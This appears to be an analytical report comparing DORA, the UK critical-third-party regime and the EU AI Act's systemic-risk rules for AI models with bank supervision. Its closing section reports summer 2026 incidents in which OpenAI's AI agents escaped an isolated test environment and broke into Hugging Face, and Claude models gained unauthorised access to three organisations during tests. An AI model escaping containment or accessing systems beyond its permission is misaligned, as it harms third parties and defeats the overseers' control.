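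*The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by the securities markets authority, ESMA, describes the three steps the authorities take to designate critical suppliers. They begin with registers in which every financial firm lists its technology contracts. With national supervisors, they then assess how much damage a supplier's failure would do, whether financial firms use it for critical functions, and how easily those firms could replace it. A supplier that looks critical gets a formal notice and can argue against designation before the final decision.

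Replaceability also appears in the Basel formula for large banks, but DORA classes a supplier only as critical or not critical, with no equivalent of a bank's final score and surcharge. The act also counts indirect dependence. If a bank buys software that runs on another company's AI model, the bank's reliance can count towards designating the model developer as critical.

Each designated supplier gets a lead overseer, normally the authority whose sector accounts for most of the assets held by the supplier's financial customers. The overseer can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes. The supplier pays fees to cover the cost of oversight.

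The overseer can fine a supplier for withholding information, resisting an inspection or failing to report what it did about a recommendation, but not for weak systems alone. The maximum fine is 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could be fined up to €1 million a day and about €182 million in total, which is half a percent of its annual turnover.

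A supplier has 60 days to say whether it will comply with a recommendation or to explain its refusal. It pays no fine for refusing, but the overseer can publicise an inadequate explanation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is weakest against the most important suppliers, since regulators designate a company as critical partly because its customers would struggle to leave. Before punishing such a supplier, an overseer would have to weigh the harm to the banks that use it, much as a bank supervisor worries that a public sanction will start a run.

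Overseers also have limited power outside the EU, where they can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities don't object. Many of the suppliers belong to American groups. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control European regulators would have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

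### The first EU list

On 18 November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes cloud providers, consultancies, telecoms companies, data-centre operators and financial data firms. Five of the 19 belong to groups with a large business in general-purpose AI models.

| Group | Its own models | Other developers' models it hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Anthropic's Claude, among others |
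| Microsoft | MAI and Phi | OpenAI's, among others |
| Amazon | Nova | Anthropic's Claude, among others |
| IBM | Granite | Meta's Llama, among others |
| Oracle | None of note | Cohere's and Meta's, among others |

Bloomberg and SAP, also on the list, have trained narrower models for financial and business data. The list names the companies without giving reasons, but ESMA describes the designated services as ranging from core infrastructure to business and data services. Several of the designated companies, such as Google Cloud EMEA Limited, are European subsidiaries whose parent groups train the models.

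The first full cycle of oversight began in 2026, so it is too early to tell whether overseers will be strict.

### The UK's critical third parties

The UK regime is younger and narrower. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, then oversee the supplier jointly.

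One of these regulators usually starts the process with a recommendation, and the process takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The Treasury consults the supplier before deciding. It can also designate a supplier without a recommendation, and can later remove a designation. A minister therefore controls entry to the regime, as the US Treasury Secretary does through his veto on the Council, whereas in the EU the supervisors decide on their own.

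The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no suppliers for over a year. The House of Commons Treasury Committee pressed for designations and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

The Treasury made its first four designations on 13 July 2026, choosing the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies that sell cloud services in Britain. In November it added the asset manager BlackRock, which sells the Aladdin investment platform, along with Bloomberg and three companies that provide payment or back-office technology, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. That makes nine, and the government expects the total to stay small.

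Designated suppliers must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains. They must also test against severe scenarios, assess their own compliance and prepare for the orderly end of a service. The last duty resembles a small part of a bank's resolution plan, since it concerns how customers would cope if the supplier stopped providing the service.

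Unlike the EU's overseers, the UK regulators can write binding rules for these suppliers. They can publicly censure a supplier, or restrict or ban its services to financial firms, but the statute gives them no power to fine it. This leaves them few options between public censure and a ban that would also hurt the banks.

### The Bank Service Company Act

The United States has an older and weaker tool, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. It lets federal bank regulators examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank did the work itself. On paper, this is a strong inspection right, and regulators can use it without first designating the company as critical.

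The act's weakness is that regulators' authority over a supplier depends on its contracts with individual banks. No official has to identify the suppliers the whole system depends on, there is no public list of them, and they take on no special duties for being important. Since 2022 a supplier has had to warn its bank customers, but not regulators, about serious outages likely to last four hours or more. Congress wrote the act with services such as cheque sorting and bookkeeping in mind, so how far it covers a general-purpose AI model is open to argument.

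### Banks' reliance on a few AI models

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, identified concentration among providers of AI models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, reached a similar view, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026).

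A survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026 found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% two years earlier (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, against 77% for those they built.

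The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the relationships that firms reported, and the three largest cloud providers for 79%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The 2024 shares were 44% and 73%, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The rise may be partly due to changes in the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions between the surveys. The model market still looks less concentrated than the cloud market, but switching models may not help much if the new one runs on the same cloud as the old one.

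A bank can reduce many risks by spreading them, but this doesn't protect banks from the failure of a supplier they share. Suppose ten banks each use a different AI model, and each model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten banks lose their model that day is practically zero. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 1%. The average number of banks affected is the same, so a supervisor who looked at one bank at a time would see no difference.

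Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyze mathematically the risk shared by AI agents (systems that take actions as well as make predictions) built on the same model. Both work for the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They conclude that adding more such agents cannot dilute the common risk, and that regulators would have to limit the shared dependence in advance. Their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet calibrated the theory to real deployments. If they are right, DORA and the UK regime address only part of the problem, because they try to make important suppliers more reliable but do not cap how many banks may depend on one.

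### No designation for AI models so far

By early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated a company whose main business is developing AI models. Both had designated Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but described them as cloud and technology providers. Examiners may come across these companies' AI services, particularly where banks buy models through the cloud, but that is different from overseeing a developer on the grounds that banks rely on its models.

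At a conference in Paris on 2 December, Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank said she expected an AI firm to be added to the list "sooner rather than later". Marc Andries, who helps direct DORA oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria and were interested in joining, but gave no timetable.

For now, regulators are acting through the banks. A statement by the three EU authorities on 31 July 2026 set out how financial firms should manage the risks of frontier AI but put no new legal duties on developers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. The statement will still affect developers through their contracts, because banks must secure rights to audit their suppliers and to leave them. The FCA likewise expects firms to know when they rely on a single model and to have a fallback.

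The developers' reported interest in designation is striking, given that MetLife went to court to escape its own. A likely explanation is that this kind of designation is much less burdensome. It brings no capital requirement and no limit on growth, and official oversight may reassure banks that are deciding whether to buy. A supplier may therefore welcome the label, though it doesn't promise government support.

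### Duties without a guarantee

Systemic importance has brought these companies heavier oversight, with duties to keep services running, report incidents and submit to inspection. Neither regime gives a supplier deposit insurance, emergency central bank loans or anything like the systemic risk exception. If a designated cloud provider or AI developer ran out of money, its shareholders and creditors would have no claim to public help.

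A government might still feel compelled to keep a failing supplier's services going, especially if banks could not switch quickly to another. No designated supplier has failed, so nobody knows whether a government that had not promised a rescue would refuse one in a crisis. Continuity plans should make a rescue less necessary if they work and customers use them. Customers' use of them looks doubtful, since only a minority of firms in the UK survey had tested their plans for leaving a supplier.

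Even on reliability, the rules fit AI imperfectly. Shelby points out that resilience rules focus on interruptions, whereas an AI model can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. A lending model might misjudge a new group of borrowers for months without any outage to report. Overseers could ask suppliers to monitor accuracy as well as availability, but that would involve the overseers more closely in how the models work.

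This oversight does not cover dangerous capabilities. If a developer released a model that could find and exploit flaws in banks' software, its own service could run perfectly all year and pass every continuity test while criminals used the model to attack the developer's customers. Financial regulators worry about this, but they mainly ask banks to strengthen their defences. Denis Beau of the Bank of France, for example, suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security fixes.

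UK oversight covers only the resilience of the services a company sells to financial firms, and DORA's oversight has a similar purpose. Neither gives financial regulators the power to test a model for dangerous abilities before its release or to block the release. The EU's rules on those abilities are in the AI Act, which can apply to a developer with no banks as customers.

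## The EU's systemic-risk rules for AI models compared with bank supervision

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies that develop "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most capable general-purpose models. The duties apply whether or not any bank uses the models. The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, but the Act applies it to models instead of firms. The duties took effect in August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them.

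### How a model enters the class

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The model's provider is the company that puts it on the market. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

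Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the EU's definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on matters such as health, security and fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products others build on the model.

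Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capability is hard to measure directly, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

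Outsiders can estimate training compute if they know the model's size and how much text the developer used. During training, the developer feeds text into the model in small pieces called tokens and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each parameter needs about two operations per token to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out the adjustment. This gives a common rule of thumb:

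training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table applies it to models whose developers have published both figures.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, 2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
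| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

Meta's figure for its largest Llama 3.1 model is also 3.8 × 10^25. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25. The rule of thumb gives a minimum, because the Act also counts the computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating artificial training data.

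DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, was trained with about a third of the computation set as the EU's threshold but came close to much more expensive models on many tests. The law firm Pinsent Masons sees this efficiency as a reason to reconsider how informative the FLOP count is.

### Why the threshold catches more models each year

Computation gets cheaper while the law's threshold of 10^25 operations stays the same. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run at the threshold takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. If a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, the same run costs about $7 million two years later, and more companies can afford it.

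Developers are also using more computation to train models. Epoch AI estimated that the amount used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. A developer whose runs are a tenth the size of the leader's crosses any fixed threshold about 20 months after the leader, if both developers' runs grow fourfold a year. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, compared with a handful at most when legislators chose that threshold in December 2023.

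In calculating the capital surcharge for systemically important banks, the Basel method measures each bank against its rivals, while the American Method 2 uses fixed coefficients. The AI Act combines the two approaches. It defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds a fixed threshold. A model that only matches the best models of 2023 can therefore trigger the presumption without meeting the definition.

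A fixed threshold can also miss capable models. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (January 2024) predicted that a FLOP threshold would become less useful, because smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) changed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left the threshold at 10^25 FLOPs.

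### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Large training runs take a lot of planning, so a provider normally knows in advance that it will meet the condition and may have to notify the Commission before the model exists. Bank rules can take longer to apply. For example, Silicon Valley Bank failed before its first Federal Reserve stress test.

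When a provider notifies the Commission that its model meets the condition, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the class. Kutterer compares this to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, which also lets companies rebut a presumption. An AI provider has to justify being left out, whereas in the MetLife case the American council had to justify designating the company and lost in court.

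The Commission's guidelines require a provider that claims its model presents no systemic risk to show this from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Hacker and colleagues interpret the Act more generously, arguing that a highly capable model with near-perfect safeguards should be able to avoid the systemic-risk rules because Article 3 defines systemic risk separately from capability. Their argument has some support in the text, but the Commission has a practical reason to look at capability alone, since safeguards can fail and users can remove them from some models. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could still accept Hacker and colleagues' reading.

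The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training, or substitutes such as its cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
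- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

The last two criteria come closest to measuring how many people depend on a model, the kind of importance that concerns bank regulators. But the Annex does not weight the criteria, so the Commission has about as much discretion as the American council had over insurers.

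The Commission must publish a list of the models classified as having systemic risk. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. Article 52 gives no similar option to a provider that notified its model without contesting the presumption that it belongs in the class, even though the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that the models in the class may change as the state of the art advances.

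### The dispute over binding rules in 2023

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. A company that sold software for screening job applicants would have had strict duties, while the developer of a model inside that software would only have had to cooperate. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch, the governments of the member states agreed to extend some of the strict requirements to general-purpose AI and to settle the details later. According to Kutterer, a developer could have avoided these requirements by banning high-risk uses in its terms.

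The European Parliament's text of June 2023 went further. It required developers of foundation models, as general-purpose models were then commonly called, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with the help of independent experts. It also required developers of models that generate content to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training.

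In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy responded with a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", Reuters reported. Developers would publish model cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and limits, and would face no sanctions at first. The three governments argued that the danger lay in how people used AI and that untested rules could hold back European companies. France and Germany also had their own companies to protect, such as Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) also lists Spain among the governments that challenged Parliament's more rights-centred text that autumn.

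The argument was partly over where to set the threshold, as it had been when American regional banks lobbied against the $50 billion threshold. Negotiators considered compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. GPT-3's training compute was about 300 times the lowest figure, while no model then on the market is known to have reached the highest. The final threshold of 10^25 covered GPT-4 but none of the models that Mistral had released.

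Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. Parliament obtained binding duties for every general-purpose model, further duties for the most capable ones, and enforcement by a new AI Office within the Commission. It gave up applying its risk-reduction duties to all foundation models. The three governments had to accept sanctions, but the final law lets providers show compliance through a code of practice, contains exemptions for openly released models, and limits the strictest duties to a small group. The rebuttal procedure also helped developers. The negotiators worked in private, so it is difficult to tell which side's pressure produced each concession.

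### Duties in the Act

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. A provider has to:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and give the documents to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

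A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out. They lose these exemptions if their model is classified as posing systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise during development. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

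The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include a developer's own financial trouble.

### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into steps

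Article 55 sets goals but doesn't define an adequate evaluation or an acceptable risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the missing detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models in the systemic-risk class. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow the Code has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

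Suppose a provider notifies the Commission on 1 March that its new model will cross the threshold, and plans to release it on 1 September. By 29 March, four weeks later, it must have a safety and security framework that explains how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must give the AI Office a copy within five business days of approving the framework.

The provider then identifies the risks to examine, which for every signatory must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. For each risk, it describes how harm could occur, tests the model for the relevant abilities, and estimates the harm's likelihood and severity. Independent outside evaluators normally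 take part in the testing, but the Code allows exceptions, for instance if the provider can't find qualified ones.

Next the provider compares the results with risk tiers that it defined in advance. In a simple scheme for cyberattacks, tier 1 could cover models that explain known attacks, tier 2 models that help an expert find new software flaws, and tier 3 models that break into a well-defended network on their own. The provider might accept tier 2 as long as it monitors users for abuse. If the model falls in tier 3 and the safeguards are too weak, the provider must not release it until it has reduced the risk to a level it has defined as acceptable.

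The provider sends the AI Office a model report by the release date, with the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. It normally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months. After release, it monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents by set deadlines.

| Incident | First report due after the provider learns of its model's involvement |
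|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code gives the AI Office far more to examine than Article 55 does on its own, but the provider designs most of the tests and sets its own limits. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) criticises the Act for letting private companies make key decisions about what counts as systemic risk. A company can weaken its own checks, as Silicon Valley Bank did when it responded to a warning from its risk model by changing the model's assumptions. The Code reduces this danger by requiring providers to set risk tiers in advance and give written reasons for changes. Its success will depend on whether the AI Office has enough expert staff to notice when a provider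 has set a limit too high.

### Comparison with bank supervision

The table compares the rules for models in the EU's systemic-risk class with those for the largest banks. The bank entries come from American rules, except the fine, which comes from European Central Bank (ECB) supervision because that is the closer comparison.

| | Largest banks | AI models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What officials classify | The banking group | Each model |
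| Measure | A score for size, connections and similar factors; assets | Capability, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision |
| Loss-absorbing capital | Surcharge and long-term debt | None |
| Failure planning | Resolution plan that regulators review | None |
| Testing by the authority | Yearly stress test | Possible, but not routine |
| Resident examiners | Yes, all year | No |
| Power to stop activity | Limits on growth and dividends; closure | Order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
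| Fines | Up to 10% of yearly turnover (ECB) | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Tiers within the class | Yes, with rising requirements | None in the Act |

The Act classifies models, so a company can have one model in the systemic-risk class and several outside it. The AI Office supervises how the company handles the first model, but doesn't supervise the company as a whole. No rule limits the company's debts or requires shareholders to put up money against the harm its models might do. The Act also doesn't require a plan for the company's bankruptcy. An insolvent developer might lose the staff who guard its models against theft and watch for misuse, so even a regulator concerned only with harm would have reason to ask for such a plan.

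Article 92 of the Act (AGORA, *EU AI Act*, 2024) lets the AI Office test a model itself when the provider's documents aren't enough to tell whether it is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office may hire independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Bank regulators test the largest banks every year, whether or not they suspect a problem. An examiner who works at a bank all year can also notice a worrying decision before anyone writes it down, while the AI Office depends mainly on providers' reports.

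A bank needs a charter before it opens, but an AI developer can release a model without a licence. A signatory to the Code can release its model once it has sent in its report, without waiting for approval. The Commission's main powers apply after release. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding.

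Withdrawal works best when the provider runs the model on its own computers. If the developer has published the model's weights (the trained parameters), a withdrawal order stops only further distribution, and anyone who has already downloaded them can keep using the model. Even with a hosted model, the Commission might hesitate to cut off everyone who relies on it.

Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines when a provider intentionally or negligently fails to carry out its duties. Critical technology suppliers, by comparison, can be fined for failing to cooperate but not for having weak systems. An AI developer with €30 billion of yearly turnover could be fined up to €900 million, while the ECB could fine a bank with the same turnover up to €3 billion.

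Requirements for banks rise with their systemic importance, whereas the Act either classifies a model as posing systemic risk or does not. Carey considers this a break with proportionality, since the Act otherwise regulates AI in several levels according to risk. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has the same statutory duties as one trained with 50 times as much. The Code softens this by allowing less demanding assessments for models that are similar in safety to, or safer than, ones already assessed. But this adjustment depends on the provider's reasoning, whereas a formula determines a bank's surcharge.

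The AI rules are stricter than those for banks in some ways. A provider may have duties before its model is finished. One authority also applies the rules across the EU, so no government judges its own national champion. The Basel Committee has to guard against that danger in bank supervision.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk is mainly about contagion through the connections between parts of the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up a board to watch for threats to the financial system, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system that could seriously harm the internal market and the wider economy. Kaufman and Scott's widely cited academic definition contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with breakdowns in its parts.

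The AI Act's concept of systemic risk starts with the abilities of a single model. The European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. If a criminal group used such a model to develop a dangerous pathogen, many people could die without any chain of failing institutions. That would fit the Act's definition but would be a poor example of systemic risk in finance.

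The Act's definition of systemic risk probably leaves out harm from a shared flaw in a less advanced model, because such harm doesn't require an advanced one. Suppose 500 employers screen applicants with software built on the same older model, and the model wrongly rejects people with a particular disability. Each employer's mistake is ordinary by itself, but applicants can't escape it by applying elsewhere. Hacker and colleagues call this a single-model systemic risk and compare it to growing one crop everywhere. It resembles the case of ten banks that all depend on one AI supplier.

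The Act includes something like contagion in its requirement that the risk can spread across the value chain, from a model to the products others build on it. But this risk spreads downstream from one source, while banking regulators also worry about losses that move between institutions and return to where they started. Carey adds that finance traditionally deals with failures inside a system, while many AI risks come from how a model interacts with the society around it. Regulators can also study a long record of financial crises, whereas most of the large-scale harms that concern the AI Act have not happened yet.

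Stout (2024), in *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act*, compares the Act's concept of systemic risk to the Hand formula, a test for negligence in American law. Under the formula, a person is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. For example, if a €5 million safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a €1 billion accident, the expected loss is €10 million, so omitting the safeguard is negligent. The comparison fits the Act's focus on likelihood and severity, but it fits the classification rules less well because Article 51 takes no account of what precautions cost. Stout notes that the Act classifies models in advance, whereas a court applies the formula to one party's conduct.

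### Critics and defenders of the Act's concept

Kutterer calls the EU's definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk tautological. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, and a systemic risk must be specific to those capabilities, so neither definition identifies which abilities are dangerous. She adds that most of the risks OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models.

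Hacker and colleagues show that what qualifies as a systemic risk depends heavily on the word "specific". If it refers to a type of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, hardly anything qualifies, because older models pose that risk too. If it covers any risk found in advanced models, including ordinary errors, almost everything qualifies. They conclude that the Act most likely refers to a significantly higher level of risk. On that reading, help with biological weapons counts if a frontier model gives an attacker much more help than an older model would. This reading seems the most workable, and it matches the Code's use of capability tiers. But under it, a severe risk stops counting once ordinary models pose it to the same degree.

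Hacker and colleagues point out that a model can lose its place among the most advanced because competitors have improved, even though its own dangers and uses are the same. The Code's four compulsory risks also leave out large-scale discrimination. Hacker and colleagues prefer the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, which applies its systemic-risk duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and requires them to assess effects on fundamental rights. A user count is a simple measure of reach, but it would miss a dangerous model with few users, so it could supplement the compute test but not replace it.

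Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a separate category for general-purpose models is inconsistent with risk-based regulation. He says regulators should address particular applications, weigh benefits as well as harms, and rely on evidence. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in 2023. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, supported his research. His argument is strongest for harms such as biased hiring, which depend mostly on how the employer uses the software. It is weaker for a model that can help plan a cyberattack, because no law-abiding business stands between the model and the harm.

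Kutterer defends the systemic-risk tier despite her criticism of its wording. She thinks it extends the risk-based approach to dangers that can't be identified from any single use, and that it burdens a small number of companies while helping the many that build on their models. She also suggests how the Commission might make the concept more specific. A study for the Commission on Russian disinformation treated severity and reach as substitutes, so very dangerous content could pose a systemic risk even with a small audience. The same approach to AI models would cover both a rarely used model with extreme abilities and a less dangerous one that millions of people use. Gstrein and colleagues see the rules as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, which they think could set a global example if the EU can enforce it.

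Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk broadly and state separately which models carry the extra duties. Legislators could then keep a compute threshold as a practical way to focus regulators' time, without implying that smaller models are harmless. This would answer much of the criticism about clarity. American banking law already works partly this way, since regulators can treat a bank as risky even if it falls below an asset threshold. For now, the user counts in Annex XIII give the Commission some room to designate a widely used model below the compute threshold. The provider could object that Article 3 requires systemic risks to be specific to high-impact capabilities and that its model's risks are not. No court has yet decided how the two provisions fit together.

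## How the EU has enforced its systemic-risk rules on AI so far

The Commission's first serious use of the systemic-risk rules concerns accidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December 2026 it had sent both companies two rounds of questions but had announced no penalty. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

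| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties begin |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers |
| Late August 2026 | First binding requests for information |
| October 2026 | News reports name OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients |
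| 6 November 2026 | Further questions to the two companies |
| 24 November 2026 | The Commission receives their replies |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | Reported date for opening formal proceedings |

### A year of duties without powers

For the first year, developers had to notify the Commission of their most advanced models and reduce the risks, but the Commission could not fine them for failing to do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. The panel can't have helped much, because at the end of July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the 60-member panel had "recently held its first meeting".

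The AI Office relied on talks with developers. The European Commission says it received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how they handled risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, remembers the approach as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In the spring, news of Anthropic's Mythos model, which has advanced hacking abilities, led a member of the European Parliament to ask whether the EU had the expertise to supervise such systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied that once the EU's enforcement powers took effect in August, developers would have to answer requests and, where necessary, give access to their models. Until then, the EU could get only the access that companies chose to offer. Anthropic had offered the EU's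 cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The year was lenient, but it was not forbearance, because legislators had not yet given the Commission a power it could decline to use.

### The summer 2026 incidents

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test. The agents got past the protections of an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents joined the attack.

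Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake at Irregular, a company that helped run the tests. The mistake gave the model a real internet connection when it should have been working in a simulation. Anthropic added that the attacks used fairly simple techniques and succeeded against poorly protected services.

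The two cases raise different questions about risk assessment. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier the company had built, so a regulator would ask whether it had underestimated them. In Anthropic's case, the barrier was missing, which points to poor checks on an outside contractor.

The Hugging Face attack came weeks before the Commission gained its power to fine. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A Commission official told the same publication that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

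### From requests to a planned investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that Virkkunen had confirmed the requests that week.

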